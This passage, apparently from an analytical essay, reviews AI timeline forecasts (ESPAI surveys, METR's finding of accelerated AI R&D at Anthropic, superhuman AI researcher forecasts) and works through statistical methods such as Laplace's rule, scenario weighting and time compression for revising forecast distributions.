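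ESPAI's respondents expected the mathematics problem to be among the last tasks machines would manage. In the 2023 results, its 50% date was even later than HLMI's. The two dates can be consistent, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still need years for a problem that had defeated them all. But anyone who expected HLMI in the 2040s mainly because they thought machines would lack original ideas until then has lost the best support for that date. Forecasts based mainly on the difficulty of house wiring or surgery are barely affected. The 2016 respondents were too optimistic about folding laundry, so the record gives no reason to think that AI researchers' dates for physical tasks are too late.

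Benchmarks are also an unrepresentative sample of work. Forecasting surveys can include only questions that will have a clear answer within a few years, which favours tasks that a computer can score, and those are also the easiest to train a model on. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose problems come one at a time with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. Progress on the questions that resolve first will therefore tend to overstate progress on other work.

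Many jobs require the ability to learn from mistakes, which is still hard to find in current systems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a July test of this ability, in which models played a complicated board game repeatedly but showed little sign of learning.

The AI Digest survey offers more direct evidence on how much benchmark forecasts reveal about HLMI. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the year's events about as well as those who expected it sooner, so a year of benchmark results gave no good reason to prefer one group's date to the other's. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that it would be naive to conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030 because the participants were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030.

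That would make sense if the two groups disagreed mostly about what the benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. Erdil could expect the same scores as Lifland but think them a poor guide to the rest of the work people do. The 2019 survey found no significant link between near-term and long-term forecasts, which fits this explanation, and Levermore doubts that near-term accuracy is much evidence of long-term accuracy.

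Revenue is harder for Erdil's side to dismiss than test scores, because customers pay for usefulness. Even the AI Digest participants, who were more optimistic than almost anyone, expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. Yet $100 billion a year is small compared with what the world pays for labor, and a company can earn that much by speeding up programmers and office workers without being able to replace them.

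Forecasts for whole occupations would test the HLMI dates better than any benchmark, and a few can soon be checked. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform people at driving a truck by 2027 and at working in retail by 2031.

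## What could make machine intelligence arrive sooner than the surveys say

A survey date already reflects what the respondents expected when they answered. If they expected computers to keep getting cheaper, cheaper computers are a reason to bring the date forward only if prices fall faster than they had assumed. The HLMI date of 2047 comes from October 2023, so any adjustment should depend on how far events have departed from what a researcher could reasonably have foreseen then. LEAP's experts had seen a good deal more when they gave their date of 2050 in April and May 2026.

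In 2016 ESPAI's organisers also asked which inputs had mattered in the past. They told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in ten years, and asked how much less progress there would have been if it had become only five times cheaper, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. They also asked how much less there would have been with half the funding, half the research effort, half the work on training data or half the progress in algorithms. Respondents generally thought that each cut would have substantially reduced the decade's progress but not stopped it.

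Those answers describe the years before large language models, but they show how the inputs depend on each other. Suppose someone thinks that halving funding would have cut progress by 30%. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, doubling funding would multiply progress by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Progress would less than double because it also depends on having researchers and ideas to spend the extra money on.

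### Computing power and investment

With more computing power, a company can train larger models and run more experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A respondent who extended that trend in October 2023 would have expected training runs roughly a hundred times larger by the end of 2026. That growth was foreseeable, so only respondents who expected the trend to break soon have a reason to change their dates because of it.

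Much of the growth in training compute comes from spending rather than better chips. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the largest training runs rises about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the cost of a single run would go from $100 million to more than $600 billion in ten years, so the trend has to slow at some point unless AI earns enough to pay for it.

So far its earnings have grown even faster than the cost of training. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 it covers. This apparent acceleration may come from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so as Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined rate moves towards tenfold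 even if neither company speeds up.

Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast once it makes up most of the total, and it can't for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, and growing eightfold a year for two more years would bring that to $6.4 trillion, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. They could grow that much only if AI took over a large part of human work, so forecasting such growth means forecasting something close to HLMI. If revenue falls short of expectations, investors have less reason to pay for the next round of data centers, and computing power grows more slowly.

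Experts seem to have underestimated investment in AI. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected private AI investment to grow by only about 12% a year. If an expert's date for AGI depended on investment growing that slowly, the revenue figures are a reason to move that date earlier.

### Better algorithms and sudden breakthroughs

Better algorithms let a company get the same results from less computing. Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with training runs that grow 4.5-fold, it gives

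4.5 × 2.8 ≈ 13

so the largest models improved as if their computing power had grown about thirteenfold a year. Researchers call this combined quantity effective compute. The people who answered ESPAI publish many of these better algorithms themselves, so they could certainly have allowed for a steady stream of them.

A sudden breakthrough is harder to allow for. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, had been rising at a roughly constant rate. That rate approximately doubled around the arrival of reasoning models and then stayed roughly constant.

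Nobody who answered in October 2023 had seen those models. But the field had produced surprises before, and anyone forecasting over several decades should have assumed that more would come. A new breakthrough therefore justifies an earlier date only if such advances turn out to be bigger or more frequent than the forecaster assumed. A lasting doubling of the pace within a year of the survey was probably more than most respondents expected, although the survey had no question about this.

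The faster progress that follows a breakthrough can also be temporary. A new method often brings quick gains while companies have spent little on it and have room to spend more, but the gains slow once they spend as much as they can. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizable share of computing budgets.

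### Competition between companies and states

Competition could speed up progress mainly through its effect on the other factors. Companies that fear falling behind borrow more, build more data centers and release models sooner. Google DeepMind, for example, launched four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. But frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can spread the same improvement over more models.

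Rivalry can also hold research back. Anthropic removed details from a published assessment of its research, calling them "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When companies hide their methods, competitors have to repeat the work, though copying and theft still spread the methods. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model.

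By October 2023 ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, and the United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Respondents could see that both companies and countries were competing, so competition alone is little reason to expect machine intelligence sooner than they forecast. It is a stronger reason to doubt that anyone will slow down voluntarily.

### The feedback loop in AI research

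When AI does AI research, it helps produce AI that is better at research. A company uses its current models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so its researchers find better algorithms sooner. They use those algorithms to train a more capable model, which helps with the research more than the old one did, and the cycle repeats.

Better AI speeds up the search for further improvements, but each round of improvements leaves harder ones to find. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is larger. Suppose the first doubling of effective compute from software alone takes 12 months. If better AI cuts each further doubling to 70% of the time of the one before, the doublings take 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months, and even an endless series would fit into 40 months. Some physical limit would end the series, but only after an enormous amount of progress. If instead each doubling takes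 20% longer than the last because improvements are getting harder to find, the doublings take 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months, and AI has sped up research without causing an intelligence explosion.

AI also has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Effective compute is the product of two things:

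effective compute = training compute × gains from better algorithms

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Let s be the share of past growth that came from algorithms. For the total to grow twice as fast, progress in algorithms must speed up by a factor k, where

(1 − s) + k × s = 2, so k = 1 + 1/s

k is 3 when s is one half and 2.5 when s is two-thirds. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

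Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb–Douglas, in which labor and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of discovery = √(labor × experiment compute)

A company needs four times the labor to double its pace of discovery with the same computing power, and nine times the labor to triple it. After some months at the higher pace the easy ideas are gone, so the AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra roughly estimates that a company whose progress has doubled because of AI must be getting about ten times as much out of its researchers. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

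### What ESPAI's respondents thought of the loop

ESPAI has asked about explosive progress mainly as something that would follow HLMI. It asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the probability that global technological progress would then become dramatically faster, for example ten times faster. In 2016 the median answer was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty.

The organisers also described the feedback loop and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. In their version, AI does nearly all research and development, and within five years the loop makes technological progress more than ten times as fast. Of the respondents who got this question in 2016, 12% called the argument quite likely to be right, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Researchers therefore knew the idea well, and about half gave it at least even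 odds.

The respondents may have gotten the order of events wrong. In the 2023 forecasts, AI researcher was one of the occupations that machines would take over only *after* HLMI. Someone who expects that order has little reason to think automated AI research will make HLMI arrive sooner. Different respondents supplied the two dates, and people could also have allowed for AI tools speeding up human researchers a little. But of all the factors here, ESPAI's respondents are least likely to have included a strong feedback loop before HLMI.

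### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that such a loop may have begun. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

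METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

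Other reasonable ways of analysing the same index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

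Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". They cover the parts that matter most for a feedback loop. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version, notes that the reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted too. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's are very unsure how to put it together.

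There are still some reasons to trust the result. METR had the right to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it did. Its team had not expected to find much acceleration, so the finding is unlikely to simply reflect its expectations. Anthropic had also been more cautious than METR in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's August risk report described AI as speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

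Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### Rival explanations and other companies

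The same figures could also mean that Anthropic got the gain from large-scale training in reasoning a year or so after OpenAI did. On the Epoch index, nostalgebraist writes, OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025, a change visible even in its public models. Each company's rate has doubled only once, so the industry is not moving four times as fast as before.

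This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025. It fits less well with the claim that AI is causing most of the acceleration now, but readers can't weigh the two because the evidence for that claim is secret. Anthropic's future scores should help to separate the two explanations. They should keep rising at about the new rate, or slow down, if reasoning training explains the change, and rise ever faster if AI is speeding up research more and more, unless easy ideas run out first.

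Google DeepMind's evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but it did find that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

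Less than two months later, in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

The two statements may not conflict. AI can help with many parts of the work while the slowest part, such as waiting for a large experiment, sets the overall pace. The lab may also have changed quickly that autumn. But the October finding deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes a new measurement, because it came from a formal assessment, while the executive was describing his own company's products and gave no number.

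### Longer tasks and harder judgments

METR's time horizon is another measure of progress, covering models from several companies. METR's trend uses a 50% success rate, which gives longer horizons than the 80% rate used in the LEAP panelists' forecasts. METR (2026) reports that in its original data the best horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. At these rates, yearly growth in the horizon has risen from 3.3-fold to tenfold. On METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours.

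Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes just over six doublings. Models would get there in autumn 2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in the middle of 2030 if each took seven months.

The human times behind these figures are uncertain. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in METR's January 2026 set, people had been timed on only five, and METR estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

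If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the growth rate stays the same. Even a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress at the current pace. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to unusually skilled people, the doubling time itself could be wrong. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

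A bigger problem is knowing how long the tasks would need to be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that it is unclear what time horizon would mean that coding is fully automated, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The horizon also leaves out work that a computer can't check, such as choosing between research directions, and reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so this weakness may delay progress rather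 than stop it.

All the ESPAI surveys took place before METR first published its measurements of this trend in March 2025, although researchers in 2023 could see that models were getting better at code. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts knew the earlier figures but expected growth to slow after that year, so several more years of tenfold growth would surprise them.

### Forecasts of superhuman AI researchers in 2027

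In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues drew the boldest conclusion from METR's findings. All of the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. A company would have one when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

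They started from METR's estimate that progress has doubled and that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. From this they inferred that AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. (Eighty percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They then made several extrapolations:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing what to work on | July or September 2027 |
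| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's forecasting model in which AI now multiplies the pace by 1.7 | February 2027 |

The model's date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up, of 1.2, in May 2026.

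These dates agree quite well, but they are not five independent pieces of evidence. Most of the methods rely on data about one company, and several would give later dates if METR had overestimated AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report was the biggest influence on their forecasts. They also warn that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are unlikely to change the main conclusions.

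In August, even the fastest version of their model put the chance that AI would be multiplying the pace by at least 1.7 in November at less than 4%. A result that surprising can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. They took it to mean that the model was wrong, but had not settled on why when they published.

Research taste is the weakest point in a forecast for 2027. In a typical run of the forecasting model that matches the new estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But METR's staff found nothing useful among the evaluations that public AI models designed. Anthropic's internal models may be better, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. Still, a forecast for 2027 depends on the forecasting model's result, which is hard to reconcile with what METR's staff found.

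Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also mentions many sceptics.

A Superhuman AI Researcher is not HLMI, because it might be unable to do physical work, such as repairing a roof, which ESPAI's definition of HLMI includes. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI is closer to LEAP's definition of AGI than to HLMI.

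### What could slow the loop down

Research consists of many tasks, and speeding up one of them helps only until the others take up most of the time. A discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa of METR uses coding as an example. If researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and can't replace one kind of work with the other, then even instant coding would at most double their output. Cotra's rough estimate requires research labor as a whole to become ten times as fast, which is possible only if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up took no more than a tenth of researchers' time at the start.

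Computing power for experiments is a similar limit. Cotra's model assumes that extra labor can partly make up for scarce computing power, because researchers can choose experiments more carefully and run smaller ones. If it can't, the loop is much weaker. The table shows, under three assumptions, how much faster discovery becomes when labor speeds up but computing power for experiments stays the same.

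| Labor speeds up by | Cotra's model (square root) | Labor replaces compute less easily (harmonic mean) | Labor can't replace compute at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | No change |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times | No change |

In the middle case, discovery can never become more than twice as fast, however good the AI gets. Cotra thinks discovery at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of two to three. If that is right and AI is the reason, the two more pessimistic cases look doubtful. If the acceleration comes mostly from reasoning training, any of the three cases could still be true. Compute for experiments also grows every year, so the limit is not fixed.

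Human staff are another input that can't grow much faster. Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in staff and computing but left out automated research, which might make up for the slower growth.

Physical work may delay HLMI more than anything else. Better software could make robots easier to control and faster to design. But someone still has to build the factories, and a robot that learns by handling real objects can't learn thousands of times faster than the objects move. Roboticists in 2023 knew about these difficulties and could allow for them, but they may not have allowed for a very large AI research workforce working on them. No current measurement shows how much that workforce would help.

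### Regulation and deliberate slowdown

Governments and companies could also decide to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged AI companies to go more slowly because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Christiano has also called for a pause. A company that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up, so such proposals usually involve the whole industry or several countries.

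A law that only delays the public release of finished models would hardly affect the date of HLMI, which depends on what machines could do. A model's developer could still use it for research before release. The same law would directly delay LEAP's AGI, which has to be commercially available. To delay HLMI, a government would have to restrict training, computing power or the use of AI inside the companies.

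ESPAI respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science when forecasting HLMI, but not whether an agreed pause would count as one. Any who thought it did would have left a pause out of their answers, just as the AI Futures Project leaves a substantial slowdown out of its forecast for 2027. Two years without progress would triple the wait for someone who expects superhuman AI researchers a year from now, but would add only about a tenth to the wait for someone who still expects HLMI in 2047.

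## Revising a survey distribution with later evidence

ESPAI's 2023 respondents answered before reasoning models existed and before METR studied Anthropic. An analyst who wants a current forecast can still start from their answers and adjust the curve for what has happened since. There are several ways to do this, and almost all need at least one number from outside the survey.

### Removing the years that have passed

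The 2023 forecast by Grace and colleagues gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. HLMI has not arrived, so the first 10% of the probability is gone, and the other 90% has to be scaled up to 100%. If F(t) is the original probability for year t, then

P(by t, given no arrival so far) = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

For 2047 this gives (0.50 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 44%. The median also moves later, to the year when the original curve reached 55%. That is about 2054 if the hazard rate is constant between the survey's 50% and 80% dates.

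The date moves seven years later, even after a period of rapid progress, because the formula uses only the fact that HLMI is not here yet. It would give the same date if AI research had stopped in 2023.

The analyst has to account for evidence of progress separately, by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if HLMI were coming by 2047 than if it were coming later. A chance of 44% is odds of 0.8 to 1. With a ratio of 3, the odds become 2.4 to 1, or 71%. A ratio of only 1.25 would bring the chance back to 50%, so even weak evidence of progress can cancel the effect of the years that have passed.

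Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio, which is the weak point of this method. Someone who always expected AI to do well on tests and badly at physical work would estimate it to be close to 1.

The same formula works for years that haven't happened yet. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, suggests using it if you are sure that AGI is at least a few years away. His estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8.0%, and it fell to 4.6% when he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025. This implies that he had put a probability of about 3.6% on AGI arriving in the five years through 2025.

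### Laplace's rule

A base rate usually comes from how often something has happened before. AGI has never happened, so the naive base rate is zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this problem. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first trial, all values of that chance from 0% to 100% are equally likely. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

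1/(N + 2)

Each further failure lowers the chance a little. Multiplying the chances of failure together gives the probability of at least one success in the next t trials:

P = 1 − (N + 1)/(N + t + 1)

AI became a research field in 1956, so there have been about 70 years of failed attempts. The rule gives a 22% chance (1 − 71/91) that machine intelligence will arrive in the next twenty years. The chance reaches 50% after 71 years, in 2097.

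*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains why the rule usually gives too high a probability for events that have never happened. With N = 0, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. It would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years, although ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast.

The answer also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, give the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If a trial is a decade, the chance of an earthquake in the next ten years is 33%. If a trial is a year, it is 48%. They recommend a formula that gives the same answer in any unit. After T years without the event, the chance of it in the next t years is

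P = 1 − 1/(1 + t/T)

For AGI this also gives 22%, because after 70 years of failures it hardly matters whether we count in months or years. But like Laplace's rule, their formula gives a high chance of success in the early years, and they warn against using it when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

### Davidson's version

Davidson kept Laplace's method of learning from failure but replaced the 50% chance of success on the first trial with a more plausible number based on comparable cases. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, in a median of 75 years. After allowing for having picked only successes, he settled on a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, or about 1 in 300 in the first year. Famous mathematical conjectures suggested a first-year chance of about 1 in 170, though he considered them the least relevant comparison.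 His preferred range was 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and he called all of these arguments fairly weak.

If the first-year chance is 1/M, the chance of success in the next t years after N failures is

P = 1 − (M + N − 1)/(M + N + t − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where M is 2. The table applies the formula to the twenty years from 2026, with four possible start dates. Computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable around 2000, the first digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols around 1650.

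| First-year chance | Start in 2000 | 1956 | 1945 | 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 43% | 22% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 5% | 5% | 3% |

The start date matters a lot under Laplace's rule but very little when the first-year chance is low. Seventy years of failure reduce a yearly chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that a very low estimate has to come from believing, before anyone tried, that AGI would be extremely hard, because the failures so far are not strong enough evidence. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends that people who can't choose a start date average over several. Under Laplace's rule, the average for start dates of 2000, 1956 and 1945 is 28%.

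Davidson counted calendar years as trials, but he also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. By one measure, the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had typically grown by 4.3%. At those rates, AI gets about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

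Davidson's 15% estimate counts growth in computing power as trials, so he had to decide how much growth in computing was equivalent to a given growth in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. Research effort had roughly doubled in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. He also had to guess future spending, and his cautious guess of $100 million for the largest training run by 2036 was far too low.

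One reader of Epoch AI's summary objected that a "first trial" of AGI is too vague to have a probability. A more common objection is that the chance of success should rise as technology improves. Davidson tested this by assuming that AGI requires several separate achievements. He held the chance of AGI in the first century fixed, and his probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The change is small because he made no assumption about how many achievements researchers had already completed.

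The simplest way to combine a base rate with a survey is a weighted average. The revised survey gives HLMI 44% by 2047. With a fifth of the weight on Laplace's 22%, the result is 40%, and with the same weight on Davidson's 5% it is 37%. (Davidson's AGI covers only cognitive work, so the match is not exact.)

Giving the base rate a weight of one fifth may already be too much. Researchers know how long their field has been trying, so their survey answers already reflect that evidence and much that the base rate ignores. In 2026 the base rate is more useful for checking a claim that AGI is almost impossible than for correcting the forecasts of thousands of researchers.

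### Splitting the future into scenarios

Sometimes a forecaster can't give a single probability but knows what it depends on. Suppose there is a 30% chance of fast progress over the next decade. HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 in that case and a 15% chance otherwise. The total is

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 34.5%

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of fast progress raises the total by 6.5 points, so the total is 28% if that chance is 20% and 41% if it is 40%.

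New evidence should change the scenario weights. If forecasters see something three times as likely under fast progress as otherwise, the 30% weight on fast progress becomes 56% and the total probability becomes 52%. Davidson updates the weights on his base rates in the same way. He started with equal weights on first-year chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then updated on the fact that AGI had not been developed by 2020. The weight on 1 in 10 fell from a third to 7%, because if that chance were right, AGI would probably have arrived long before then.

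The method works only if the scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap. If a scenario is vague, people can decide afterwards that it was the one they meant. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing observable triggers in advance. For example, they would rethink the assumptions behind long timelines if AI could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research.

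A survey's percentages may not be probabilities, so they can't always be used as weights. The 23% for rapid progress in *Introducing LEAP*, for example, is a predicted share of votes.

### Compressing time

If AI speeds up research, work that would have taken 20 years takes less time. For example, if research doubles in speed two years from now, the remaining 18 years of work take 9, so a date 20 years away moves to 11 years away.

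Some of the work may not speed up, such as building factories or testing robots. If that is half of what remains, nine years of work still take nine years and the other nine take four and a half. The date is then 15.5 years away. In general,

new wait = d + (T − d) × (u + (1 − u)/s)

where T is the old wait, d the delay before research speeds up, s the new speed and u the share of the remaining work that can't speed up. In the second example, even infinitely fast research would leave a wait of 11 years. The formula also assumes that the slow work and the fast work happen one after the other. If a program of robot testing runs alongside the research and needs the full twenty years, faster research doesn't change the date at all.

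To revise a whole curve, the analyst applies the formula to each date. The latest dates move the most. If the pace of work doubles two years from now and all the remaining work speeds up, a date 80 years away moves to 41 years away.

The speed is the hardest number to choose. METR's figure for Anthropic is close to two, with index scores rising by about 29 points a year instead of 15, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. But this figure covers one company and tasks with clear goals, so it may not apply to everything HLMI requires.

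Repeated doublings would shorten the wait much more than a single doubling. If the pace of research doubled every two years from now on, 20 years of work at today's pace would take only six. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But only acceleration that respondents did not expect should shorten the estimated wait.

### Correcting for late forecasts

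If past forecasts were too late, an analyst can shorten the waits that new ones predict. The obvious method is to multiply each new wait by the past ratio of actual to predicted waits. If past events took half as long as forecasters expected, a predicted wait of 20 years becomes 10.

This assumes that errors about small milestones carry over fully to HLMI, which is doubtful, because forecasts for the two can move in opposite directions. In 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, and their 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. But the 2019 survey's 50% date for AI writing a bestselling novel was 2034, compared with 2059 in 2016.

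A partial correction is therefore more sensible:

new wait = old wait × r^c

Here r is the ratio of actual to predicted waits, and c is the share of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, that carries over. If r is one half and c is a quarter, the multiplier is 0.84 and a 20-year wait becomes about 17 years.

The ratio is uncertain. Todd found that most forecasts from the past 18 months were too slow, but ESPAI's 2016 task forecasts were about right over their first six or seven years. The correction works better for old surveys than for new ones, because people who answered in 2026 had already seen the earlier forecasts fail.

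### Counting the same evidence twice

The acceleration at Anthropic could raise the likelihood ratio in a forecast, add weight to a fast scenario, compress time, or make past forecasts look too slow. An analyst who used it in all four ways would count one finding four times. For example, compressing time by a factor of two shortens a 20-year wait to 11 years, and a multiplier of 0.84 then cuts it to about nine, even if both adjustments come from the same benchmark scores.

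Davidson warns of a similar mistake with base rates. Someone might choose a high first-year chance because AI research is growing quickly, then measure trials by the number of researchers, which counts the same growth twice. Removing past years can also count evidence twice, because Laplace's rule already includes the failures up to 2026, and anyone who answered a survey in 2026 knew that HLMI had not arrived.

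As a precaution, the analyst can list each piece of evidence and assign it to only one operation. If two operations depend on the same facts, the analyst should use the one with the clearer link to the arrival date.

### Choosing a starting point

How much revision a forecast needs depends on where it comes from.

| Starting point | What it already includes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | What AI researchers knew in October 2023 | More than three years of missing evidence |
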